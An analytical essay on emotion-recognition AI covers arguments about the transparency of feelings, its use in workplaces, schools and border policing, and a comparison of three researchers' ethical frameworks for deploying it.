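An ideal system would reduce the last figure to zero, which is a point in its favour. But von Schenk and colleagues think people usually hold back from accusing others partly because they would have to answer for a mistake, and that consulting an algorithm may weaken this sense of responsibility. A spouse with an ideal system might make many more accusations about feelings, even if none were false. The experiment involved text and strangers, so it can't show how couples would behave.

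The second step is the weakest. People already check whether others feel the emotions they show, and they often mind when the two don't match. Studies in van Kleef and Côté's review found that people trust and cooperate less with partners whose smiles seem inauthentic. In another experiment, women who had to hide their emotions while discussing an upsetting topic built less rapport with their partners. No machine had exposed their feelings, so hiding them seems to have been enough to reduce rapport.

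Long marriages also cast doubt on the claim that transparency alone would ruin apologies. A wife of thirty years may know that her husband is still annoyed and accept his apology anyway. If apologies can survive that much transparency, they don't depend on ignorance of the other person's feelings, though they may depend on nobody treating those feelings as the final test. The wife can let the annoyance pass, and her husband can tell her she has misread him. Prégent sometimes also describes the worry as one about "authoritative interpretations" that override what people express. On this version, a system does harm when people treat its reading as a ruling on whether the apology was sincere, which is easier to defend than the claim about transparency alone.

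### Would people adapt?

If everyone could see each other's feelings, people might soon learn that most apologies come with some irritation and most polite smiles with some boredom, and this might make them more tolerant.

Prégent replies that the new practices would not serve the same purpose. Apologies exist partly to let people take responsibility for a wrong before they feel guilty about it, which would be impossible if people judged apologies by the guilt a system detected.

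This is a good reply to a society that judges apologies by emotion readings, but not to one that sees the readings and gives them little weight. People accept promises although they know that the person promising will be tempted to break them, and they could come to accept apologies in the same spirit. Which habit would develop may depend on who sees the readings. Old friends could probably learn to give them little weight, but a frightened patient would find it much harder, and patients often meet new doctors. Prégent also acknowledges that the dissertation's analysis is largely Western, and calls for research on how people in other cultures value control over how readable they are.

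### People who would gain

Autistic people have more difficulty, on average, recognising other people's emotional expressions. In the Universiteit Leiden interview *AI and emotion recognition*, Prégent says that glasses with emotion recognition might be a great help to them, but prefers to concentrate on the risks because technology companies already promote the benefits. This benefit is still only a hope, but it is a serious possibility that a general ban on individuals using AI to read each other's emotions would rule out.

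The benefit of emotion-reading glasses depends on what they report. Most people at a party understand the host's polite smile as a hint that it is getting late. An autistic guest who misses the hint would benefit from glasses that explained it. Glasses that revealed the host's hidden irritation would give the guest information the other guests don't have, and might still leave the hint unexplained. A tool that interprets what people are deliberately communicating would therefore do more to help the guest understand what the others understand, without exposing what the host is tactfully hiding. It would also be harder to build, because it would have to interpret the situation as well as the face. Friends can often help without any device by saying plainly that they are tired and want to go to bed.

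Some people might want others to read them more easily. Parkinson's disease can alter a person's facial expressions, so relatives may think the person is bored when they are enjoying themselves. If that person chose to show their family an accurate reading of their emotions, they could express what their face no longer does. Prégent's argument gives no reason to object, since it is meant to protect people's control over how they come across. The person would need real control over the display, including an easy way to turn it off.

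Deception by a partner is a harder case. A man may fake affection for years to keep access to his wife's savings, and an accurate reading could warn her. Prégent grants that readings might prevent such harm, but argues that kindness and deceit both rely on the freedom to control one's expressions. Checking everyone would therefore catch some deceivers but also weaken everyone's ability to be tactful and reassuring. Prégent would allow closer scrutiny only in narrow, high-stakes settings that already have their own rules of evidence and accountability.

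This is a persuasive case against checking everyone, but it offers much less to the wife, who has lost her savings and might reasonably care more about that than about other people's dinner parties. A better reason for her to hesitate is that the system reads emotions, and she wants to know his plans. He might feel real affection for her and still steal from her. She would learn more about the savings from a bank statement. An honest husband might also say "I love you" on a morning when he feels mostly tired. In the interview with Universiteit Leiden, Prégent worries that readings could destroy the trust people normally place in those words. Jealous and controlling partners would want the same tool, and they could treat a refusal to use it as a confession.

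### Who sees the reading

A teacher who privately checks an emotion-reading watch, sees "frustration" and takes a breath before answering loses nothing, and the student may get a more patient reply. If the same reading appeared on the student's tablet, it would defeat the teacher's purpose. So the argument applies mainly to readings seen by the person an expression was meant for, or by someone judging the person who made it, and only weakly to private self-monitoring. Prégent accepts that choosing to use the technology on oneself raises different concerns.

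For the uses the argument covers, Prégent proposes three principles for regulators. People should keep reasonable control over how others interpret their expressions, which means limiting real-time readings in personal relationships and in roles such as teaching. Where an expression is part of an apology, reassurance or care, the law should count the act itself rather than the emotion a system detects behind it. Nobody should be penalised for feelings that don't match the attitude they express. This last principle would keep readings out of disciplinary procedures and other judgements of a person's sincerity, even if every reading were correct.

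The first two would be difficult to enforce between private individuals, because regulators cannot observe private conversations such as the brother's apology. Regulators could more easily require consumer devices to show only the wearer's own readings, and only to the wearer, with exceptions for assistive tools. The third is easier to apply, because employers and schools keep records of how they assess people. It would also cover the teacher's watch if the school supplied it and the head could see the data.

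## Emotion AI at work, in schools and in policing

Employers, schools and police forces can use emotion AI on people who can't use it on them. An employer can then cut a worker's pay, a school can mark a student as inattentive, and the police can take someone aside for questioning. Most of the research concerns workplaces, where people were paid to manage their expressions long before software monitored them.

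### From display rule to score

In 1983 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term emotional labour for the work of producing or suppressing feelings to show the emotion a job requires. A flight attendant does this when she stays cheerful with a rude passenger. She may change only her expression (surface acting) or try to change how she feels (deep acting). Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, cite research linking emotional labour to stress, burnout and lower job satisfaction.

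A display rule is a norm about which emotions to show, such as "be friendly to customers". People can use judgement in applying it. A call-centre worker can drop the cheerful voice for a customer whose husband has just died, and can make a little less effort at the end of a shift because the supervisor hears only a few calls. Software scores every call against one fixed definition of friendliness, and a score below the employer's cut-off counts as a breach of duty. Boyd and Andalibi point out that a worker who shares a customer's frustration may lose points for negative emotion while doing what the company wants.

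In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers, six of whom knew their employers used emotion AI on them. One was a customer service representative whose software prompted her during calls if it rated her as not "perky enough". "You get a whisper," she said, "'Hey, we need you to smile more.'"

According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Burger King announced a headset assistant called Patty that tracks whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you. Tracking these words isn't emotion recognition, but it also makes courtesy a duty that employers measure.

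A cashier can say "thank you" without feeling grateful, but if a system claims to detect gratitude, the cashier has to feel it or become a better actor. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a teacher whose face and tone of voice were part of her performance metrics for remote lessons. Her employer used the readings to coach teachers, told her how she should be feeling about her lesson plans, and warned that teachers who didn't comply "might not get rehired". Stark and Hoey predicted that people would adjust their attitudes to fit such measures. This employer demanded that adjustment, though the teacher described controlling her face and lowering her voice, but not changing her attitude.

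Roemmich and colleagues also noticed that workers use emotional labour to protect themselves. A pleasant manner satisfies employers and hides what workers think of them. A system that could detect the feelings behind that manner would remove this protection, while employers could still require workers to be pleasant.

### How common it is

Nobody reliably knows how many workers have their emotions scored by software. Nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees, according to the consulting firm Gartner, cited in The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), but that figure includes other kinds of monitoring, such as location tracking and screenshots. Biometric Update's *Scanning for emotions coming out of the AI shadows* (2022) noted that companies and government surveillance agencies don't reliably report their work on emotion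 scanning.

Forecasts and market estimates are little better. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry estimate that half of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor their staff's mental wellbeing by 2024, but in 2026 journalists were still pointing mainly to patents and individual vendors. One estimate put the market at about $23 billion in 2022. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* cites another, in which the market triples to $9 billion by 2030, which implies that it is now worth about $3 billion. The two estimates presumably measure different things, and neither includes the number of workers affected.

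There is better evidence about what companies would like to do. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon for tracking emotions through the voice and Nvidia for inferring them from audio. Meta's patent is for a wearable that analyses emotion from the wearer's voice and surroundings. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* reports that it would also coach the wearer, and that Meta doesn't regard a patent filing as evidence of a planned product. The Irish Times also notes that companies never commercialise most patents.

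Boyd and Andalibi searched such documents more systematically in December 2020 and found 86 US patent applications for emotion recognition that mentioned using it on workers or job candidates. The most common industry was customer service, and 11 applications covered job interviews. Almost half (41) didn't describe their training data. Some of the systems detected only anger, conflict or other negative states, so their readings could only count against workers. Others would learn which agents were good with angry callers and send them more of those calls, exposing the most skilled agents to the most abuse. One application suggested that employers could use the results for "laying-off underperforming employees".

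Employers can already buy some emotion AI products. The Irish Times mentions Imentiv AI, a start-up that offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* lists earbuds that measure workers' stress and wristbands that track muscle fatigue. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes a market for products used in recruitment and throughout employment, including devices that use brain data to monitor attention.

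The Decoder reports that MorphCast, an emotion AI company, responded to the European Union's workplace ban on the technology by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area. California approved its own ban, *Assembly Bill No. 1883*, on 30 September 2026.

### What people expect and what some workers have experienced

*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, reports a survey of 395 US adults, most of whom were current, former or future employees. Of these, 289 came from a sample matched to the national population and 106 from an extra sample of people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. Participants rated workplace scenarios like those in Roemmich and Andalibi's survey of comfort, then described in their own words any benefits and risks of emotion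 AI at work. The researchers sorted these answers into themes.

| Benefit mentioned | Share | Risk mentioned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support and awareness | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Earlier detection of illness | 15.9% | Employers believing wrong inferences | 36% |
| Better management of work | 15.4% | Unfair decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33.4% |
| Safety | 10.9% | More power for employers | 19.7% |
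| Less bias | 3% | Discrimination | 15.9% |

About 32 per cent saw no benefit to themselves. The researchers' scenarios suggested several benefits and no risks, so their framing probably does not explain the contrast. But the percentages include only what people thought to mention. While 7.6 per cent wrote that they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the software, many others might do the same without having mentioned it.

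Corvite and colleagues report that people from marginalised groups made up 71.7 per cent of those who saw no benefit in the technology and 82.6 per cent of those who hoped it would bring more support. The first figure alone is therefore not good evidence that these groups were more hostile to it. People who get little help at work may have more to hope for from the technology as well as more to fear.

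Most of these participants were imagining a system they had never used, but six interviewees knew that their employers used emotion AI and described their experiences. At one call centre, staff had to sign a consent form for camera tracking to keep their jobs, and a colleague who didn't sign had to leave. Another colleague's performance review, based partly on emotion tracking, suggested that the person was dissatisfied, and managers then began to doubt that person's ability to do the job.

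In the worst case, a healthcare aide described a co-worker who had not told their employer that she was pregnant. The employer raised concerns about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients, and she felt forced to disclose the pregnancy to explain them. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. This account is second-hand, and 15 interviews can't show how often such things happen, but they are evidence that the harms people predicted in the survey are not all speculative.

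There is less research on applicants. Roemmich and colleagues cite a survey by Mantello and colleagues in which job seekers had negative attitudes to emotion AI that varied with cultural background. It is also harder for applicants to find out that the software misread them, because a rejection usually comes in a short email, whereas an employee may hear about the mistake from a manager.

### Schools

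Latif and colleagues suggest that schools could use emotion recognition to measure students' moods and engagement, and that teachers who know how their students feel teach better. Picard's piano teacher example relied on the same idea. The idea is plausible, but evidence that teachers benefit from understanding their students doesn't show that cameras provide that understanding.

In 2018, Chinese media reported that a secondary school in Hangzhou had installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds and classified their behaviour and facial expressions. One pupil said they no longer dared to let their attention wander.

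Nathalie DiBerardino and Luke Stark argue in *(Anti)-Intentional Harms* (2023) that systems that infer engagement from a student's appearance misread what the student intends. During a geometry lesson, a girl might stare at the ceiling because she is trying to picture the next step of a proof, while the boy beside her looks at the teacher and nods but is planning his weekend. Software that scores posture and gaze will probably rank the boy higher. The girl is engaged because of what she is trying to do, which has no fixed appearance. More cameras wouldn't solve the problem, because they would record her gaze more precisely but not its purpose.

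Teachers also judge attention by looking, but a teacher can ask the girl what she is thinking about and change their mind when she explains the proof. A score that goes straight into a report on her gives her no chance to explain. This matters less when a school uses only averages, for example to find out which part of a lecture lost the whole class's attention. Even then, a school that rewarded teachers for the averages would encourage entertaining lessons over difficult ones.

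Students can also respond by learning to look engaged, which takes attention away from the lesson. Some indirect support for this comes from adults. One disabled participant in Corvite and colleagues' study thought they would spend "a massive amount of energy" on acting in the expected way, even when alone in an office, and that this would leave them distracted and unproductive.

### Policing and borders

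Latif and colleagues write that emotion recognition could help police identify threats of violence and terrorism, detect lies and tell genuine victims from people who are acting. The last use is especially worrying because some people report an assault calmly and others laugh from nerves. A system that treated visible distress as a sign of a genuine victim could discredit the people it was supposed to help.

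iBorderCtrl, a research project funded by the European Union from 2016 to 2019, tested a system for screening travellers. They answered questions from an animated border guard while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly indicate lying. In an early test with about 30 people, the developers reported an accuracy of roughly 75 per cent. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it judged 4 of 16 answers to be false. One person's session proves little, but it is about what an accuracy of 75 per cent would lead one to expect.

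That accuracy would be useless for finding rare liars. If 10 out of 10,000 travellers were lying about something important, the software would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 2,500 honest people. Only 0.3 per cent of its flags would be correct. Even if a flag led only to a few more questions, a border post would need enough staff to question a quarter of all travellers, and those staff would have no better way of spotting the seven or eight liars among them.

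The largest relevant evaluation examined a US Transportation Security Administration programme that trained airport officers to look for behavioural signs of fear, stress and deception. The agency spent about $900 million on the programme from 2007. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reviewed evidence from more than 400 studies. It reported that people detect deception from such signs no better, or only slightly better, than chance, and recommended limiting the programme's funding. Software might in principle notice signs that officers miss, but if developers trained it on officers' judgements, it would learn to copy judgements that are little or no better than chance.

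Outsiders usually can't check what emotion AI police forces use. In 2021, a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. He said the software was meant to support judgements made about people without credible evidence. This is one anonymous person's account, and no published evaluation shows how accurate the system was. For someone held in such a station, the system's accuracy may matter less than whether officers believe its results.

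### Harms to groups and institutions

Some of the damage from emotion AI would remain even if every victim received a remedy, such as a manager repaying a lost bonus or a border officer apologising. This is because the damage goes beyond wrongs to particular people.

**Unequal power.** Supervisors can see their workers' anger scores, but not the other way round. This gives the employer, who already controls the job, a further advantage in any dispute about pay or workload. In one of the patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi describe, the system's owner, probably a manager, could mark conversations as "a problem", and the model would be retrained on those marks. A worker who challenged a later score would then be challenging a measurement based partly on the manager's own opinions.

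Consent does little to correct the imbalance of power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) suggests that people shouldn't have to give up their privacy for a job. Some participants in Corvite and colleagues' study said they would refuse to work under emotion AI, but the researchers note that many people can't afford to quit. Schoolchildren and people at a border have even less choice.

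**Chilled expression.** People may stop showing disagreement if their faces could get them into trouble, even when the software never flags them. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a federal immigration officer who said it was already unsafe for officers to voice how they felt about certain changes. He feared that emotion AI would reveal which officers disliked the changes. At the call centre with the tracking cameras, staff complained about the system only in person, to keep it off the record.

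Hiding reactions at work also harms the organisation, because a manager who proposes a bad plan may not find out that it is bad. In a police state the harm is much greater, because people often discover that others share their anger by seeing it. The evidence that emotion AI in particular makes people hide their reactions is still mostly interviews and predictions, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

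Some systems misread certain groups more often than others, as the audit of basketball players' photographs suggested. These errors do more harm when many organisations use the same system. A candidate rejected by one prejudiced interviewer can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the same software, a candidate it misreads will get the same result from each of them. The rejections will also seem to confirm one another independently, although they all come from the same software.

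According to Corvite and colleagues, employers already expect more emotional labour from women, racial minorities, autistic people and service workers. Even without errors, scoring workers' emotions would enforce those expectations most strictly on the people who already do the most emotional labour. Roemmich and colleagues add that if a system wrongly flags workers of colour as angry, an employer who feels obliged to act could bring them into contact with the police.

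Equal accuracy wouldn't stop employers from judging candidates by one culture's norms. Software that measured visible enthusiasm perfectly in everyone would still give a low score to the candidate Kim describes, who was brought up to show respect through restraint. The score would be accurate, but the employer would have decided to treat visible enthusiasm as a qualification.

A developer's choice of labels could reach thousands of workplaces and classrooms whose managers never thought about it. Human managers also impose their own norms, and a restaurant is entitled to choose its style of service, but that style applies only to one restaurant. Of the 86 patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi studied, 52 came from applicants in the United States. The systems probably don't capture everyone's manners equally well, though these figures don't prove that they encode American ones.

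Better technology would therefore help with concentrated errors but barely change the pressure to conform. It would probably worsen the other two problems, because more accurate readings would give employers more power and workers more reason to hide what they feel.

### Safety, wellbeing and fairness

The strongest case for monitoring is that it could prevent accidents. Latif and colleagues describe systems that monitor drivers' fatigue, attention and stress, and cite experiments in which anger made people drive worse. Those experiments do not show that detecting a driver's state prevents crashes.

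Fatigue is a more promising target than anger. A camera can detect a driver's eyelids closing, which is dangerous whatever the driver feels, so the system doesn't depend on a theory of emotion. A team leader at a plant with dangerous machinery told Roemmich and colleagues that detecting fatigue could reduce accidents. She was much more worried about software that detects anger, because furious people rarely go on to hurt anyone. Some survey participants hoped that emotion AI would identify violent colleagues, but workplace violence is so rare that almost all the flags would be false, as at the border.

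The evidence that emotion AI improves wellbeing is weak, though some of the hopes for it are reasonable. One survey participant wrote that a system might notice a relapse of their obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did. But Boyd and Andalibi cite research in which emotion recognition was less accurate in a real workplace, and adding information about context didn't fix the problem. Another participant expected that knowing they were being analysed would itself damage their mental health.

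A private warning on their own phone would give the person with obsessive-compulsive disorder the full benefit. Sending the same warning to an employer adds a risk, and the employer in the pregnancy case also began by expressing concern. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies quoted in The Irish Times, thinks expression-tracking cameras could be useful at work if employers never used them for negative feedback. Employers would find this condition hard to meet, because a manager who has seen that someone is unhappy can't easily forget it when choosing whom to promote. A company that wants to know whether its staff are overworked can first check how many hours they work.

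Only 3 per cent of the survey's participants mentioned fairness as a benefit, and most of them said developers would first have to remove bias from the software. One participant, a Black woman with a mental health condition, wrote that such a system might get past "the common problems of discrimination". To justify that hope, a developer would have to show that the software was less biased than the interviewers it replaced and that candidates' emotions predicted how well they would do the job. HireVue, a large video-interviewing company, announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis because the analysis added little to its predictions.

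A manager whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed thought emotion data could also help justify employment decisions. That could protect workers from a manager's whims, or give the manager a respectable reason for a decision already made. An employer who suspects that interviewers favour cheerful candidates could ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers, which would be cheaper than using emotion AI.

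## Ethical frameworks written by researchers

Some people who study and build emotion AI have also written guidelines for using it, including three sets from 2021. Desmond Ong, then at the National University of Singapore, divided duties between developers and operators. A group based mostly at Microsoft drew up a checklist for reducing risk. Saif Mohammad, of the National Research Council Canada, listed questions for researchers to consider before they build anything.

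The invented call centre is a good test of all three. Its software flags calls in which a worker sounds angry, and anyone who gets 15 flags in a month loses the bonus.

### Dividing the duties

*An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) divides responsibility between a system's developer and its operator so that neither can escape it by blaming the other. If a worker complains that the software mistook a cold for anger, for example, the developer might blame the employer, as the operator, for tying pay to a raw score, and the employer might blame the developer for supplying a bad one. Under the framework, the developer is responsible for the system's design and validity, because often only the developer can modify the model. The operator is responsible for how the system is used, because it knows the setting, collects the data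 and makes the decisions.

Ong also gives roles to the subject, whom he calls the "Emoter", and to the regulator. One organisation can have two roles. An employer that builds its own software is both developer and operator, and a government that scans crowds both operates the system and regulates it.

The developer's main duty is provable beneficence, which means it must do its best to guarantee that the benefits to the subject outweigh the harms. The operator's main duty is responsible stewardship of the data and the decisions that follow from them. Each duty has four parts.

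| Duty | Falls on | What it would require in the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific validity | developer | independent evidence that the anger score tracks anger |
| Minimising bias | developer | similar error rates across accents, sexes and ages |
| Generalisability | developer, with the operator's help | tests on this company's staff, headsets and calls |
| Transparency and accountability | developer | a record of whose voices trained the model and where it fails |
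| A purpose fixed in advance | operator | a written aim more specific than "better service" |
| Comparing intended and actual outcomes | operator | checks on who loses the bonus and why |
| Privacy, consent and data ownership | operator | consent, a right to opt out, deletion on request |
| Quality assurance | operator | managers who can interpret the scores, secure storage |

Peer review, an outside audit or a randomised trial could provide the independent evidence of validity. On bias, Ong points out that collecting more labels averages out the quirks of individual annotators but not a prejudice they share.

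Generalisability is the hardest duty to assign. A developer may have trained the software on actors in one country, while the employer wants to use it on staff in another. The employer can't easily test or retrain the model, and the developer has no reason to spend money on doing so. Ong argues that the employer is responsible for the deployment, so it must give the developer data from its own setting and, while negotiating the contract, demand proof that the software works there. I think this is the most useful idea in the framework, because it stops an employer from relying on an accuracy figure measured on other people. However, the data would be recordings of the staff, who would have to agree to help test a system they may not want.

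Fixing the purpose of an emotion AI system in advance guards against gradual misuse. Ong imagines a bank that analyses customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to predict who will repay a loan. The customers never agreed to that use, and nobody has shown that the data can predict repayment. An employer that bought emotion scores for coaching and then used them to set pay would make the same mistake.

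An employer that compared intended and actual outcomes would quickly see that the bonus rule doesn't work. At the error rate in the original example, even a worker who is never angry gets about 20 flags a month, so almost everyone would lose a bonus meant to reward good temper.

The employer's case for deployment therefore fails. Even much better software would fail the test of provable beneficence, because the worker bears the burden of being scored and gets little in return. The employer might argue that the software is fairer than the old system, in which the bonus depended on a supervisor's mood. That would benefit workers, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

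Ong is less firm about this than the definition suggests. He notes that the operator's and subject's interests conflict when software assesses job candidates, and asks how to weigh the subject's risk against the operator's benefit, but doesn't answer. Under the definition, the operator's benefit shouldn't count at all. Counting it would let an employer with enough to gain justify almost any harm to its staff. But ignoring everyone except the subject also seems wrong, since if a camera detects a coach driver's eyes closing, the driver may lose a shift but the passengers' lives may be saved.

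The developer also can't prove the benefit on its own, because the employer decides how to use the scores. An employer could use the same anger score to give a worker a break after an abusive call or to withhold their bonus. The developer could respond by licensing the software only for uses it has tested.

### Four factors that regulate risk

Also in 2021, Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues published *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, on how to assess and reduce the risks of a particular use. Seven of the nine authors worked at Microsoft, and another was Rosalind Picard. They worried that cheap, ready-made services had made emotion recognition available to people who didn't understand its limits. The paper names four factors that regulate risk (communication, consent, calibration and contingency) and gives three guidelines for each.

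Responsible communication means presenting the output as a prediction rather than the truth about someone's feelings, describing the system in specific terms its users understand, and telling them its purpose and limits. A screen in the call centre might show "possible raised voice" instead of "angry". Better wording wouldn't be enough, though, because withholding money at a fixed score still means treating the prediction as a fact.

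Informed consent means that people opt in before any measurement and can explain in their own words what they have agreed to. Hernandez and colleagues include bystanders, so the customers would also have to opt in if the software analysed their voices. People must also be able to refuse "without losing access to consequential opportunities", so a worker who refuses must still be able to earn the bonus.

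Contextual calibration requires training data that represent the people the system will score, models that allow for differences between individuals, and a way for users to correct the system. Developers should also break down their results by group, because a cut-off like the one in the bonus rule can turn a small gap in error rates into a large gap in pay. Suppose better software wrongly flags 1 per cent of calm calls for most workers but 3 per cent for those with a particular accent. Among workers who take 400 calls a month and are never angry, most would almost never reach the 15 flags that lose them the bonus, while those with the accent would reach that number in more than one month in five.

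The last factor, comprehensive contingency, means preparing for mistakes. Workers could review and delete their own readings, comment on the system anonymously and find out who is accountable for its effects. The software should also detect inputs unlike its training data, such as a voice on a faulty headset. The right to delete readings is incompatible with the bonus rule, because workers would have a reason to delete the flags before they were paid.

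Hernandez and colleagues suggest four ways to lower the remaining risk. An application can avoid showing explicit emotion labels, keep readings private by default, and report an outward sign, such as "closed eyes", instead of an inner state, such as "drowsiness". It can also leave decisions to a trained person who has time to check the output and accepts personal responsibility for the result. A call centre that followed all this advice would have a very different product, perhaps one that privately tells workers when their voices have risen.

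As it stands, the bonus scheme fails, and engineers can't satisfy the guideline on free choice by improving the model. Hernandez and colleagues concede that this guideline is difficult to meet where power is unequal, as in hiring. They suggest changing the system's role, for example by using it to help interviewers conduct better interviews. This lowers the stakes, but candidates still can't be sure that they can refuse without penalty. Not all of the guidelines are meant to apply in every context, so an employer could set aside the one that matters most to its workers.

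### Fifty considerations

Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, observes that researchers usually document the ethics of a dataset or model after making it, when they have strong incentives to present it well. An ethics sheet instead covers a whole task, such as recognising emotion, and people read it before they start, so some may decide not to build the system.

Mohammad's sheet for emotion recognition contains fifty considerations, grouped roughly in the order engineers work. Ten concern task design, thirteen the data, eight the method, ten the system's impact and evaluation, and nine privacy and social groups. The sheet focuses on written text, so it fits the call centre best if the software reads transcripts. Most of the considerations also apply to voices.

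The question with the widest consequences is what the system is supposed to infer. It might be what a person feels, what they are trying to convey, what a listener perceives or how emotional the words are. Buyers often assume that a product does one of these when its makers designed it for another. Mohammad thinks no system should claim to determine someone's emotional state. A vendor would then have to sell an anger score as a guess about how a voice comes across, which is a weaker reason to cut someone's pay.

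Mohammad treats faces and language unevenly. He sees little credible evidence that faces reveal feelings, but describes language as a window into the mind. Faces do provide weak evidence of feelings, and strangers who labelled the emotions in other people's social media posts were often wrong too.

Mohammad also separates conclusions about groups from conclusions about individuals. A system that knows little about a person has to rely on data about other people. Averages over thousands of calls might show that customers got angrier after a price rise, but they are almost useless for judging how one worker felt on one afternoon.

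Under another item, developers should consider why they are automating the task, who will benefit, and whether the work will shift power towards people who have less of it. The employer would struggle to justify the software on these grounds, because it gives the employer a new reason to withhold money without giving the worker anything comparable.

Some of the considerations conflict, such as context and privacy. People differ in how emotional they usually sound, so software calibrated to a worker's normal range would be fairer to someone who is always a little hoarse. But it would need to store a lot of that worker's speech. Mohammad recognises this tension and leaves developers to find the right balance without giving them a rule.

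Systems can do harm even when they work correctly, so Mohammad wants people to be able to contest the results. He suggests tools that show the most similar example that the system would label differently. A worker might find that the same sentence, spoken slightly more quietly, would not have been flagged. That would be good evidence that the score depended on loudness.

Mohammad doesn't say whether anyone should build emotion recognition, and warns that following the recommendations doesn't guarantee an ethical system. But the bonus rule breaks two of those recommendations. One is "Do not use AER for fully automated decision making", where AER stands for automatic emotion recognition. Mohammad also argues that current systems shouldn't make decisions that could harm anyone, because they can't handle how illness changes people's emotional lives.

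### Where the verdicts differ

The original scheme is unacceptable under all three frameworks, so it helps to consider variations of it. None of the researchers discusses these variations, and the verdicts are inferences from what they wrote.

| Version | Ong | Hernandez and colleagues | Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags decide the bonus | fails: workers bear the costs without the benefits | fails: refusing costs money | fails: no person makes the decision |
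| The same, with error-free software | fails, unless the employer's benefit counts | fails for the same reason | fails for the same reason |
| A supervisor checks each flag, and staff can refuse at no cost | passes only if workers benefit | can pass | no clear verdict |
| An optional display that only the worker sees | passes if it demonstrably helps | passes most easily | no clear verdict, but few objections |

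The frameworks disagree most about the version with a supervisor. Hernandez and colleagues think most of the problem is removed if workers have a real chance to refuse and a person checks the output, though they warn that experts may still defer to a machine. Ong would also want to know what the workers gain. This extra condition is useful because a worker might volunteer for a scheme that does nothing for them to please a manager, which is hard to tell from free consent.

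Mohammad's question about power remains even if the supervisor checks carefully, because the worker still has no scores for the supervisor. I think this matters more than the wording of the consent form, but Mohammad doesn't explain how to decide when a shift in power is too large.

If the software made no errors, the employer would meet nearly all of the three frameworks' requirements on validity, bias and calibration, but the scheme would still fail. Mohammad would reject the premise because he denies that machines can ever infer a person's true emotional state.

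### Do the frameworks take the technology for granted?

*Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviewed 43 works from the decade up to June 2022 and compared five sets of guidelines, including those of Ong and of Hernandez and colleagues but not Mohammad's sheet. The need to define the scope of use was the only theme in all five.

Katirai worries that guidelines distract people from asking whether to pursue the technology. Bias and unrepresentative data are often easier to fix than other problems, so researchers concentrate on them, even when nobody should be using the system. Stark and Hoey likewise think that the choice of emotion theory and proxy data is relevant to whether some systems should exist.

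This criticism partly applies to Ong and to Hernandez and colleagues, who describe how to deploy emotion recognition well and don't rule out any use. But their test is more than a formality, because a system can fail it, as the bonus scheme does. Hernandez and colleagues also tell practitioners to check whether emotion recognition is the right tool for the job. The criticism applies even less to Mohammad, who leaves open whether to build such systems and lists inappropriate uses, such as judging from travellers' faces whether they are dangerous.

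A more serious problem is that the frameworks set no consequences for failing to meet them. They don't specify which items are essential or how many a system must satisfy. An employer that met eleven of the twelve guidelines and missed only the one on free choice could claim to be 92 per cent compliant.

Research on privacy suggests that engineers favour the parts of ethics they can solve with engineering. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, reviewed 62 technical papers published between 2019 and 2024. In 39 of them, the researchers described the input data as sensitive, but far fewer said this of the emotions the systems inferred. Most mentioned the people whose data they used, but only a handful described those people's concerns. Many papers treated privacy as a matter of security, which would do little for the call-centre worker,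 because encryption would stop outsiders from hearing the recordings but the manager would still receive the anger score.

Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical methods can address some privacy concerns but leave important ones unresolved. They suggest that researchers could refuse to design emotion AI. Katirai goes further and calls the ethical problems potentially insurmountable. Neither review examined whether companies follow the advice in the three frameworks.

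### Employers marking their own work

Ong wants independent review for developers but relies mainly on internal oversight for operators. He recommends that operators appoint "consumer advocates", employees who take the subject's side and ask managers how they would feel in the subject's place. In the call centre, the employer has the most to gain from the scheme, so the party with the greatest conflict of interest faces the weakest check. An advocate on the employer's payroll may also find it hard to object often.

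The other guidelines that Katirai compared also contain little about oversight. Only two of the 57 items across the five sets are about it, one from Ong and one from Hernandez and colleagues.

Ong would reply that guidelines are meant to work alongside laws. He accepts that they have no legal force, and NUS Computing's *An AI that can read your emotions?* quotes him as saying that computer science "just doesn't have" binding codes of conduct like those in medicine. He proposes that governments audit emotion recognition as a US standards agency already tests face recognition. Such audits would reveal different error rates for different accents, but not whether the staff had freely agreed to the software or what the employer did with the scores.

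A contract could make some of the duties enforceable if the employer insisted on proof of accuracy before buying. But the contract would be between the employer and the vendor, so the worker usually could not enforce it.

Hernandez and colleagues have a conflict of interest of their own, since most of them worked at Microsoft when it was selling emotion recognition. This is a reason to notice what their guidelines leave out, such as any prohibited uses, but not to dismiss the guidelines, because most compulsory monitoring of staff would violate them.

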